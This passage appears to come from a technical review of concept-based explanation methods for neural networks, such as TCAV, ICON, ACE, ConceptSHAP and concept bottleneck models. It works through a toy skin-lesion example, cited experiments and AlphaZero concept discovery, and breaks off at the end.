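Many medical concepts are measurements, such as the size of the cell nuclei a pathologist examines in breast tissue. Dividing nuclei into "large" and "not large" would be awkward, so Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replace the classifier with a regression. They measure the concept's value c in each image and use least squares to find the vector v for which v·h is closest to c. This regression concept vector points in the direction in which the predicted measurement grows fastest.

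If r in the toy network recorded the ruler's visible length from 0 to 1, the regression would find r = ½h₁ − ½h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the two activations. This is the same direction as before. The sensitivity is again the gradient multiplied by the vector, but the researchers also proposed a score that takes its size into account:

relevance = R² × (mean sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivities)

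R² is the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression explains. The relevance is high if the network's activations track the measurement well and the sensitivities are similar across images. The researchers then divide every score by the largest absolute score, so that the scores lie between −1 and 1. The formula doesn't work for the toy network, where every sensitivity is the same, so the standard deviation is zero.

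They tested a network that distinguishes tumour from healthy tissue. Greater contrast within the nuclei pushed it towards "tumour", with a TCAV score of 0.75 and a relevance of 0.25. Correlation between the brightness of neighbouring pixels, a measure of texture, had a stronger effect in the opposite direction, with a TCAV score of 0.1 and a relevance of −1. The relevance score was also better at detecting a failed concept. The regression fitted one shape measure very erratically, and that measure's relevance was close to zero, but the t-test on its TCAV scores still gave a p-value of 0.01.

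### Concepts in text

TCAV works with any number that changes smoothly with the activations. For CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) uses the similarity between a picture of a zebra and the phrase "a photo of a zebra". For a model that writes text, one can use the logit of a particular next word.

Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, were early to apply the method to language. They trained abuse detectors on comments and posts collected before the COVID-19 pandemic, then used small sets of example posts to define two new concepts: explicit anti-Asian abuse, which contains insults or profanity, and implicit abuse, such as politely blaming China for the virus. A detector trained on Wikipedia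 comments ranked an abusive post above a harmless one 74% of the time in a mostly explicit dataset, but only 64% of the time in a mostly implicit one. The detectors' sensitivities to the two concepts helped explain this gap.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) adapts the approach to large language models by moving the activations instead of computing a gradient. The method removes the activations' existing component along a concept vector v, adds λv for values of λ between −1 and 1, and records how the answer changes. In simulated decisions about trials, credit, college admissions and medical diagnoses, the models depended substantially on protected attributes such as gender, even where changing the words in the prompt had suggested little bias. This test comes closer than a gradient to showing what the model depends on, because it moves the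 activations further. But the texts used to build a gender vector include stereotyped traits and occupations as well as pronouns, so some of the effect may come from the stereotypes.

Researchers now routinely look for such directions in language models, usually with a linear classifier or by subtracting average activations. They use these directions to measure a concept, such as whether a request is harmful, and to change the model's behaviour. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* that a direction found in one context often fails in another, for example when the style of the prompts changes.

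## When do concept scores mislead?

The toy network's ruler vector was correct only because irregular borders were equally common with and without a ruler. Suppose instead that every ruler photograph has an irregular border and no other photograph does. The activations are then (2, 0) with a ruler and (0, 0) without, so the "ruler" vector is (2, 0), and the sensitivities are

Model A: (2, −1)·(2, 0) = 4

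Model B: (1, 1)·(2, 0) = 2

Both models get a TCAV score of 1, even though rulers have no effect on Model B's output. The vector (2, 0) is the sum of the true ruler vector (1, −1) and the border vector (1, 1), and Model B's sensitivity to it comes entirely from the border. More photographs of the same kind would not reveal the error, and a significance test wouldn't either.

### Concepts that occur together

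The directions that represent real concepts often overlap. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found that the concept activation vectors (CAVs) for "beard" and "necktie" point in similar directions in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, because both often appear in pictures of men. When they moved an image generator's activations along the "necktie" direction, the faces also gained facial hair.

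Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call this entanglement in *Explaining Explainability*. They define a CAV as entangled with a second concept if every example of that concept lies further along the vector than every picture without it. To study it, they trained networks on artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes. In one version of the data, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely, and in another, triangles were the only red shapes.

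They then tested the class "striped triangles", whose label depends only on stripes and shape. With balanced data, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" scored high too. That network still recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably did not use colour. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because red always meant a triangle, and a network could have counted red as extra evidence without ever making a mistake.

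The cosine similarity between two CAVs (1 minus the cosine distance described earlier) can help reveal entangled concepts. When red and triangle always occurred together, their CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for red. The CAVs for different colours had negative similarities, so a score for "red" is partly a score for "not blue" and "not green".

### Scoring all the concepts together

Rane and colleagues argue that these errors arise because probes and CAVs examine one concept at a time. Their alternative, ICON decomposition, considers all the labelled concepts at once and asks how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains. It works on an auditing dataset, the labelled inputs on which an analyst examines the model, and has five steps:

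1. Label every input for all available concepts and for the outcome, such as the diagnosis, and record the layer's activations.
2. Find the weighted mixture of labels and the direction in the activations that vary together most strongly. Statisticians call this partial least squares.
3. Subtract what this pair accounts for and find the next pair. Stop when a new pair adds less than 1%.
4. Divide the variance that each mixture explains among its concepts. The concept with the largest weight gets credit for everything it can explain, the next gets credit only for what remains, and so on.
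5. Add up each concept's credit as a share of the layer's total variance, and report the share that no label explains.

In a set of ten photographs for the toy network, four show an irregular border and a ruler, four show neither, one shows only the border and one shows only the ruler. The correlation between border and ruler is 0.6, so the ruler alone explains 0.6², or 36%, of the variance in Model B's score, even though the score doesn't depend on the ruler. If we apply ICON to this score and leave out the diagnosis for simplicity, the border comes first and explains all the variance, which leaves none for the ruler. For Model A, the ruler comes first and explains 95%, which leaves 5% for the border.

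If the two properties were uncorrelated, the border would get 10% in Model A. ICON gives shared variance to the stronger concept, which reduces false alarms but undercounts weaker concepts that the model uses. If border and ruler always occurred together, their labels would be identical and no calculation could separate them.

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on 90 networks trained on simulated images. Only 15 of the 100 concepts affected the images, so the true importance of the other 85 was zero. For those 15, they measured how much of each layer's variance came from varying the concept. They scored each method's error from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for complete disagreement. ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in the two hidden layers they examined, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. An error of 0.34 means that about a third of the importance went to the wrong concepts.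 For the networks' final score, an ordinary regression method was slightly better than ICON.

In the simulation, correlation between concepts also distorted the probes' scores. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that probes gave the irrelevant ones grew 8 to 12 times. With ICON, it grew by at most a fifth.

The researchers then returned to their clean skin-cancer network, which had been trained without the fake microscope lens. They added the lens to between 10% and 90% of the melanoma images in the auditing dataset, which raised the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The network was the same each time, so a score for its reliance on the lens should not have changed. The probe's score rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total over all concepts and diagnoses. CAV scores were also high, and they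 fluctuated. ICON's score for the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers.

Rane and colleagues treat zero as correct because the network can't have learned to rely on something absent from its training data. But an unfamiliar dark ring could still change the melanoma score by accident, and at a correlation of 0.94, ICON might attribute that effect to the diagnosis. The result at a correlation of 0.30 is more convincing because the lens and the diagnosis share little variance.

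The researchers also applied ICON to a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. ICON attributed the prediction mainly to sex, while a probe also pointed to body mass index and a history of addiction. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, which supports ICON's attribution to sex.

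Rane and colleagues acknowledge several limits of ICON. It assumes that activations vary linearly with each concept, and it can detect only labelled concepts. A large share of unexplained variance may mean that a concept is missing from the list or that the network encodes one nonlinearly, and ICON can't distinguish the two. In the skin-cancer networks, the labels left about 80% or more of the variance unexplained in every hidden layer, and the percentages above for the lens are shares of the explained variance only. Because ICON relies on correlations, Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its findings with other tests.

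### The direction that separates and the direction that a concept adds

A CAV can also point the wrong way when nothing else is correlated with the concept. Suppose brightness, b, varies widely between photographs, independently of rulers, and adds to the toy network's first activation. For smooth-bordered lesions, the activations are (r + b, −r). The second activation shows exactly whether there is a ruler, but the first also depends on brightness. A classifier that separates the photographs as cleanly as possible will therefore ignore the first activation and have the vector (0, −1), even though adding a ruler to a photograph changes the activations by (1, −1).

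| | True ruler direction (1, −1) | Classifier's direction (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of Model A | 3 | 1 |
| Sensitivity of Model B | 0 | −1 |

With the classifier's vector, Model B seems to treat a ruler as evidence against melanoma.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, avoid this by reversing the regression. Instead of predicting the concept from the activations, they predict each activation from the concept:

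pattern-based CAV = covariance of activations and concept label / variance of concept label

For a yes/no concept, the concept direction is the average of the activations with the concept minus the average without it. Brightness averages out, which leaves (1, −1). The method also isn't affected by the scale of the activations. A classifier, by contrast, gives a small weight to an activation whose values are a thousand times larger than the others, even if that activation carries the concept.

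To find the true direction in real networks, Pahde and colleagues compared activations for the same picture with and without a concept, such as a timestamp on a skin photograph. They did this for all 13 convolutional layers of an image classifier on three datasets. The pattern-based vectors were closer to the true direction in every layer, although the classifier-based vectors separated the two sets of pictures better. Separating the pictures accurately therefore doesn't guarantee that a CAV points in the right direction.

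Subtracting averages doesn't solve the problem of correlated concepts, and can make it worse. If the ten photographs above didn't vary in brightness, the average activations would be (1.8, −0.2) with a ruler and (0.2, 0.2) without one. The difference, (1.6, −0.4), would give Model B a sensitivity of 1.2. A classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the two sets would give the direction (1, −1) and the correct sensitivity of 0.

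Rane and colleagues saw the same weakness in their other skin-cancer network, which had learned to use the lens. They took some of the test images with a lens and added a timestamp, which neither network had seen in training. The pattern-based CAV gave the timestamp about 9% of the total importance. The ordinary CAV was even less stable, with values between 0.5% and 11% on similar auditing datasets.

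### Votes that flip

TCAV scores are unstable when a concept hardly matters. In the earlier example, small errors in Model B's ruler vector gave sensitivities of 0.1 and −0.1, which led to TCAV scores of 1 and 0. A hundred times as many photographs would typically make these errors ten times smaller. The sensitivities might then be 0.01 and −0.01, but the scores would still be 1 and 0.

Wenkmann and Garreau studied how the number of random examples affects the variance of concept activation vectors (CAVs) and TCAV scores in image, income and text classifiers. The variance of the CAV fell roughly in proportion to the number of random examples, as their theory predicts, but the variance of the TCAV score soon levelled off. They attribute the levelling off to "borderline points", inputs whose sensitivity to the concept is close to zero.

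Schnoor and colleagues describe the effect with a simple model. Let μ be an input's true sensitivity and N the number of examples. The estimate then varies around μ with a standard deviation of σ/√N, and

probability of a positive vote = Φ(√N μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If μ is a tenth of σ, the vote is positive 84% of the time with 100 examples and 98% with 400. If μ is zero, it is positive 50% of the time for any N.

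The usual remedy is to divide the examples into batches, fit a CAV to each and average the scores. This reduces the variance, but each CAV is fitted to fewer examples and so is noisier, which moves the average towards 0.5. In the example with 400 photographs, four batches of 100 would give an average of 0.84 instead of 0.98.

Schnoor and colleagues' method, α-TCAV, uses one CAV fitted to all the examples and replaces the yes/no vote with a smooth one:

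vote = Φ(κ × sensitivity / standard error)

With κ = 1, the vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming nothing about it beforehand. A sensitivity twice its standard error gives a vote of 0.98, and one a tenth of its standard error gives 0.54. Setting κ to 1/√(s − 1) gives the same expected score as averaging s batches, and the variance is no higher.

For a single input and an exactly neutral concept, their formulas give these variances:

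| Vote | Variance |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 |
| Average of five batches | 0.05 |
| Smooth, κ = 1 | 0.083 |
| Smooth, κ = ½ (matches five batches) | 0.032 |

None of these values falls as the number of examples grows, because the standard error shrinks along with the estimate and their ratio varies as much as before. The smooth vote makes extreme scores less common for a neutral concept. But the sensitivity itself does approach zero, so it is a better sign that the concept doesn't matter.

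The two groups' advice suits different scores. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend several runs with a modest number of examples each, which is sensible for ordinary TCAV scores, while a single CAV is better with smooth votes. In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the variance to the classifier and report that the variance falls substantially with pattern-based CAVs. A less noisy vector helps when a concept has a small effect, but a truly neutral concept has no correct sign.

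In Schnoor and colleagues' tests on bird photographs, smoothing barely changed the ranking of concepts. Controlling for species had a larger effect. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a CAV fitted to all the birds may partly represent species. When the researchers instead compared birds with and without an attribute within each species and averaged the results, the share of positive sensitivities sometimes changed considerably.

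### Layers that disagree

The result can also depend on which layer the analyst chooses. Let f be the part of the network between two layers. Nicolson and colleagues call the CAVs v₁ and v₂ in these layers consistent if, for every input with activations a in the earlier layer,

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

Let f be the function that maps one layer's activations to a later layer's. Adding a concept vector v₁ to the earlier activations always changes the later ones by the same vector v₂ only if f is a linear function plus a function that repeats with every step of v₁. Networks rarely work this way. Many set negative activations to zero between layers, so adding 1 to an activation of 2 changes the result by 1, while adding 1 to an activation of −2 changes nothing, and no single v₂ fits both cases.

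CAVs in different layers test somewhat different things, and their scores can contradict each other. In one of the networks trained on artificial shapes, "cross" seemed to raise the score for solid red squares at one layer and lower it at the next. In a photograph classifier, "striped" raised the score for "tiger" at a late layer but had no clear effect earlier, even though linear classifiers detected stripes with over 96% accuracy at every layer tested.

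Nicolson and colleagues measured how often layers disagree about the direction of a concept's effect. Their consistency score is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.84 for the artificial shapes and 0.87 for photographs. But 23% of the scores for shapes and 14% of those for photographs were 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

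Aslam and colleagues found that TCAV scores agree better between layers near the output. With pattern-based CAVs, scores in the four layers before the penultimate layer mostly differed from the penultimate layer's scores by less than 0.25 on average. They therefore suggest that someone interested in the last few layers test only the penultimate one. This saves computation, but an error in the example photographs could affect all these layers in the same way.

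### Stripes on the left

A CAV may also represent a concept in only part of the picture. A convolutional layer produces a separate set of activations for each position in a grid, so a CAV has separate entries for each position too. If the example pictures all have stripes on the left, the CAV's entries for the right side will be close to zero, and the TCAV score will barely reflect how the network responds to stripes there.

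Nicolson and colleagues used concept activation vectors (CAVs) for specific positions to test a network trained to recognise striped triangles only on the left of an image. The CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while the scores for those on the right often didn't differ significantly from the scores for random directions. An ordinary "striped" CAV, which doesn't specify position, also scored high, so it would not have revealed that position mattered.

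An analyst can map the norm of the CAV's entries at each position in the image. If the map is uneven for a concept that could appear anywhere, the analyst can randomly flip the example images and refit the CAV.

### What counts as not having the concept

The pictures without the concept can matter as much as those with it. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with a melanoma classifier, using features that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. The linear classifiers were only 50–65% accurate when the comparison pictures were random skin photographs, but 60–75% accurate when they were photographs that experts had labelled as lacking the feature.

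The TCAV scores looked reassuring with both sets of comparison photographs. Irregular features, which doctors associate with melanoma, had high scores for the malignant class, and many scores agreed across layers. But with the second set, the CAVs for opposite features were often more similar to each other than to any other CAV. The CAV for "regular vessels" had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for "irregular vessels" and zero or less with all the others.

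This is probably because both CAVs used the same comparison photographs. Suppose visible vessels move the activations by p, and their pattern adds q if regular and −q if irregular, with p and q at right angles. If the comparison photographs show no vessels, the two CAVs are p + q and p − q. When p is much longer than q, these point in similar directions, and both mostly represent the presence of visible vessels. Comparing regular with irregular vessels directly would cancel p and leave 2q.

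Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of CAVs for the medical features could give meaningful TCAV scores. Rulers were easier to detect, with accuracy of about 80–90%, but a ruler seemed to raise the melanoma score at one layer and lower it at a later one. The CAVs at those two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to trust one more than the other.

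Small changes to the example pictures can shift a concept's score substantially, as Rane and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. People can exploit this sensitivity to make an irrelevant concept look important or to hide a relevant one.

### Checks before relying on a score

Before using a concept score to judge a model, an analyst should:

1. Count how often the concept occurs with every other labelled property in the example pictures, and add pictures of any missing combination. For a ruler, this includes smooth-bordered moles beside a ruler and irregular lesions without one.
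2. Measure the linear classifier's accuracy on pictures it wasn't fitted to. If it is near chance, ignore the TCAV score, however plausible it looks.
3. Compare the CAV with those of related and opposite concepts, and look at the pictures that lie furthest along it. For an image model, also map its entries by position.
4. Fit CAVs with both a classifier and a difference of averages, at several layers and with several sets of examples. Report every result, including contradictory ones.
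5. Report the size of the sensitivities and their standard errors along with the TCAV score.
6. Score a concept that the model can't have learned, such as an invented timestamp added to the test pictures. If it scores as high as the concept of interest, the method can't distinguish the two on this dataset.
7. Add the concept to some pictures or remove it from them, and run the model again. The change in activations shows whether the CAV points in the right direction, and the change in output shows whether the concept affects the decision.

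## Can concepts be discovered automatically or built into a model?

An analyst can only score a concept that somebody has thought of. If we test the toy network's Model A only for irregular borders, the result looks medically sensible and we miss the ruler. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, point out that the number of possible concepts is unlimited and that people may choose the wrong ones to test. When they searched an image classifier for concepts automatically, the most important one for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They then checked 50 of the training pictures and found a jersey in 48. TCAV could have confirmed that jerseys mattered to the classifier, but only if someone had already thought to test for them.

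### Clustering pieces of pictures

Their method, ACE, finds concepts for one class at a time:

1. Take about 50 pictures of the class and cut each one into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to get textures, parts and whole objects.
2. Resize every segment to the size of a full picture, run it through the network and record the activations at a late layer.
3. Cluster the segments whose activations are close together, and discard those far from the centre of their cluster.
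4. Treat each cluster as the example pictures for a concept and compute its TCAV score.

Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to find the odd one out among six image segments. Participants succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% with hand-labelled concepts. When they described a cluster in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. The clusters are therefore coherent and people can often name them, but these results don't show that the network relies on them.

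To test that, the researchers pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes they examined, the network still classified more than 80% of these pictures correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among its 1,000 classes. Scattered patches of zebra skin, for example, were enough to produce the label "zebra". For these 20 classes, the concepts were nearly sufficient for correct classification, and their arrangement hardly mattered.

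### Splitting activations into parts

Clustering assigns each segment of a picture to one concept, even if the segment shows both stripes and grass. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) replaces clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation. Its method, ICE, represents the activations at each position in the picture as a weighted sum of concept directions. Neither the weights nor the entries of the directions can be negative, so concepts cannot cancel each other out.

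Suppose a layer has two activations per position, and the factorisation finds the directions (1, 2), which we call "stripes", and (1, 0), "grass":

| Position | Activations | Stripes | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 4) | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | (3, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | (4, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| Average | (3, 2) | 1 | 2 |

If the class score is the sum of the two average activations, it is 5. One unit of stripes adds 1 + 2 = 3 to the score and one unit of grass adds 1, so stripes contribute 3 and grass contributes 2. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) explains why such contributions always add up to the score of the reconstructed activations when only averaging and a linear step follow the layer. In a real network the factorisation is approximate, so that score may differ from the model's.

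In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja describe a successor called CRAFT, which applies the factorisation repeatedly to split concepts into sub-concepts. Neither method works on activations that can be negative, which rules out the toy network and many vision transformers.

### Is the list complete?

Ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still leave out most of what a model uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore score the whole set. They measure how far an input's activations reach along each concept direction, train a small network to turn these measurements back into activations, and run the rest of the original model on the result:

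completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance)

Their discovery method, ConceptSHAP, looks for directions that make this score high while keeping the examples of each concept similar. It then divides the completeness among the concepts with Shapley values, which average what a concept adds over every order in which one could add the concepts. For two concepts, with η for completeness,

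importance of concept 1 = ½ η(1) + ½ [η(1, 2) − η(2)]

Suppose a model answers "yes" when exactly one of two equally common, independent concepts is present. Either concept alone has a completeness of 0, and both together have 1, so each gets an importance of ½. If two concepts are instead redundant, so that either alone has a completeness of 1, each also gets ½. The importance score therefore doesn't show whether the model needs both concepts or only one. TCAV can miss the concepts in the first case because each raises the score in half the pictures and lowers it in the other half.

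In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) erase combinations of concepts from a model's activations to tell whether a prediction needs both of two concepts or just either one. They look for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve the prediction when every other concept on the list is erased, and the smallest sets whose erasure changes it. If either concept is enough, an analyst must erase both to change the prediction, whereas erasing either one changes it if the model needs both. In one of their examples, "harbour" alone was enough for the model to predict "ship". They get their concept directions from captions instead of labelled pictures, but people still have to supply the words.

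Yeh and colleagues tested ConceptSHAP on pictures of 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. People identified all five from the examples it found, compared with an average of 3.0 from ACE's examples. On a classifier of film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. Adding phrases typical of one negative concept, such as "wasting my time", to reviews lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103. Phrases from a second negative concept lowered it only to 0.364, although that concept had the higher importance. The researchers suggest that the second concept helps to detect mildly negative reviews, so it matters more for completeness than for any single strong effect.

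A complete set of concepts needn't be meaningful. In the toy network, suppose we arbitrarily pick the directions (1, 2) and (3, 1). Each direction mixes border and ruler, but we can still calculate both activations from their values, and therefore the exact score of Model A or Model B. Kůr and colleagues prove more generally that, whether or not anyone understands the concepts, the error in the output is at most the error in reconstructing the activations multiplied by the most that the rest of the network can magnify a change.

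### Why random explanations passed

Kumar and Ahuja argued at CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference, that such tests had made popular methods look more faithful than they were. Any test of faithfulness needs a rule, which they call a surrogate, for recovering the model's output from the explanation. ICE's test reconstructs the activations and runs the original model on them. ConceptSHAP's test trains a network, which had a million parameters in their experiment. No reader could do either in their head, and neither rule uses the importance scores shown to the reader.

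Other tests delete the most important concepts and measure how far the model's accuracy falls. Kumar and Ahuja reject these too, because greying out a wheel, for example, may remove more than the wheel. The resulting image is also unlike any in the training data, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the missing wheel.

Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness, uses the simplest rule available:

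predicted class score = sum over concepts of (importance × amount of the concept)

It then compares the predictions with the model's output for every class, as raw scores and as probabilities. For the toy network's Model A, the concepts "border" and "ruler" with importances 1 and 3 give u + 3r, which matches the model's output exactly. Swapping the importances gives 3u + r, so a smooth-bordered mole beside a ruler gets 1 instead of 3. ICE's test wouldn't detect the swap, because the two concepts still reconstruct the same activations.

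To compare the three tests, Kumar and Ahuja made explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. They used an image classifier's last layer as a perfect explanation of itself, then randomised the importances, and finally the directions as well. The table shows the average error in the class probabilities, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap:

| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's test | ICE's test | Surrogate Faithfulness |
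|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.865 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 0.865 | 0.000 | 0.862 |
| Random importances and directions | 0.125 | 0.882 | 0.883 |

The fully random explanation did far better than the perfect one on ConceptSHAP's test. This is probably because many random directions together preserve most of the information in the activations, as in the toy example, and a large trained network can recover it.

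Kumar and Ahuja then let seven discovery methods find five concepts per class for the same classifier. ACE wasn't among them.

| Method | Error in probabilities | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder (learned dictionary of directions) | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD (MCD with cleaner image segments) | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD (several directions per concept) | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
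| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO (singular value decomposition) | 0.932 | 0.2% |

CRAFT and ConceptSHAP did about as badly as the random explanation. Finding more concepts didn't reliably help, and ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO barely improved or got worse on at least one error measure.

These results are damaging, but "unfaithful" has a narrow meaning here. ICE and CRAFT find the concepts for a class using only pictures of that class. The benchmark also applies those concepts to pictures of other classes, such as zebra concepts to pictures of chairs, where they fit poorly, and counts the resulting errors. The error of 0.628 may therefore overstate the problem for someone who only wants to know what counted towards "zebra" in a picture of a zebra. The measure also favours explanations that have the same form as the last layer, and it doesn't apply to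 earlier layers. Still, explaining why the model chose "zebra" over "horse" requires the scores for both classes, and it is hard to defend an importance value that doesn't help to predict those scores.

### Building the concepts into the model

Engineers can build concepts into a model by training a concept bottleneck model, instead of searching for concepts in a finished network. The model predicts named concepts first, then computes its final output from those predictions alone. For example, a skin classifier might output 0.9 for "irregular border" and 0.2 for "blue colour", then combine the two numbers in a simple formula to predict a diagnosis. Each training picture needs a label for every concept as well as a diagnosis.

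The main attraction is that a person can correct the model. A doctor who sees that the border is smooth can change the border score from 0.9 to 0, and the model recomputes the diagnosis without retraining. This works as intended only if the score contains only information about the border.

It may carry more. Suppose the bottleneck has one concept, "irregular border", and the model gives these scores:

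| Photograph | Score for "irregular border" |
|---|---|
| Irregular border, ruler | 0.9 |
| Irregular border, no ruler | 0.6 |
| Smooth border, ruler | 0.4 |
| Smooth border, no ruler | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the irregular-border score classifies every border correctly. But if the final step predicts melanoma when the score is above 0.8, it flags an irregular lesion only when there is a ruler beside it, because information about the ruler has leaked into the score. If a doctor sees a score of 0.6 for a plainly irregular border and raises it to 1, the prediction changes to melanoma, even though the border was already classified correctly.

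### How much leaks

One remedy is a hard bottleneck, which rounds each concept to yes or no before the final step. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, compared three hard designs with three soft ones, which pass on scores or longer lists of numbers:

| Pictures | Hard | Soft | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Objects and their parts (Pascal-Part) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
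| Objects and their parts (PartImageNet) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a model given the true concepts reached about 12% accuracy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy above the best that true concepts allow. By that definition, about 60 percentage points of the soft models' accuracy on PartImageNet came from something other than the concepts, even though those models predicted the concepts with 98–99% accuracy. According to the same paper, correcting a leaky model's concepts may lower its accuracy, because the true values replace the extra information.

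On the bird pictures, a hard bottleneck barely reduced accuracy, so a good enough list of concepts can remove the conflict. But somebody has to write that list and label the pictures, and they may leave out the same concepts as an analyst choosing concepts for TCAV.

Researchers also measure leakage one concept at a time:

leakage = (label information in the predicted concept − label information in the true concept) / total label information

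with negative values counted as zero. Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in hard models by this measure, and more in soft ones. It can miss information that appears only when the final step combines several concepts. It can also reward a model that ignores its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark with synthetic data, an ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 and a design called ECBM scored 0.002, because ECBM predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

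*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a cruder test that is harder to pass. It retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the pictures, which makes the labels meaningless. If predictions depended on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance. A label-free bottleneck, which doesn't use hand-labelled concepts, leaked a lot of class information because its final step predicts the class from continuous concept scores. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if the classes are linearly separable in a network's activations, enough random concept directions will very probably keep them separable. High accuracy from a long list of concepts is therefore weak evidence that predictions depend on what the concepts mean.

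Rounding doesn't ensure that a concept comes from the right part of the picture. Alshami and colleagues tested the bird models on artificial pictures with one attribute swapped for another, and the models detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time. The models seem to have learned which attributes usually go with each species. Correcting a concept would still change the label, but the original prediction may have come from recognising the species.

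### Chess plans without names

Automatic discovery might also find concepts that people don't have. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, became stronger than any human by learning only from games against itself. In 2022, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that researchers could still recover many human chess concepts from its activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts beyond existing human chess knowledge.

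AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers took positions where a stronger and a weaker version disagreed, and compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones from the same search. For each concept they looked for a direction v with as few non-zero entries as possible (strictly, the smallest sum of absolute values) such that

v·(activations in the preferred line) ≥ v·(activations in the worse line)

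at every step. A direction found this way tracks a plan over several moves, while a CAV describes a single input.

They then filtered the directions for teachability and novelty. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in the concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, they checked whether they could reconstruct the direction better from activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

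Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each worked through puzzles on three or four concepts. They attempted one set unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions to it, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
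| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. It later gave up its queen for two lesser pieces, a sacrifice that works only because the pawn has moved.

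The gains are large for players at this level, but they don't show that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. Studying AlphaZero's solutions may instead have prompted them to look for counterintuitive moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. The researchers made that comparison with the computer students, who learned more from the concept positions. However, those students also learned more about random positions, so some of the benefit may have come from better examples in general.

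These concepts have no names either. Schut and colleagues describe one as improving piece placement while exploiting an opponent's weaknesses, but acknowledge that it isn't clear what its puzzles have in common. They also didn't change the activations along a direction to see whether AlphaZero would choose a different move. The study is evidence that people can learn from directions they can't name, but it doesn't show why AlphaZero made a particular move.

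### Familiar concepts or accurate ones

The toy network shows what is at stake in choosing between concepts that people understand and concepts that reproduce the output. We can explain Model A's score in three ways:

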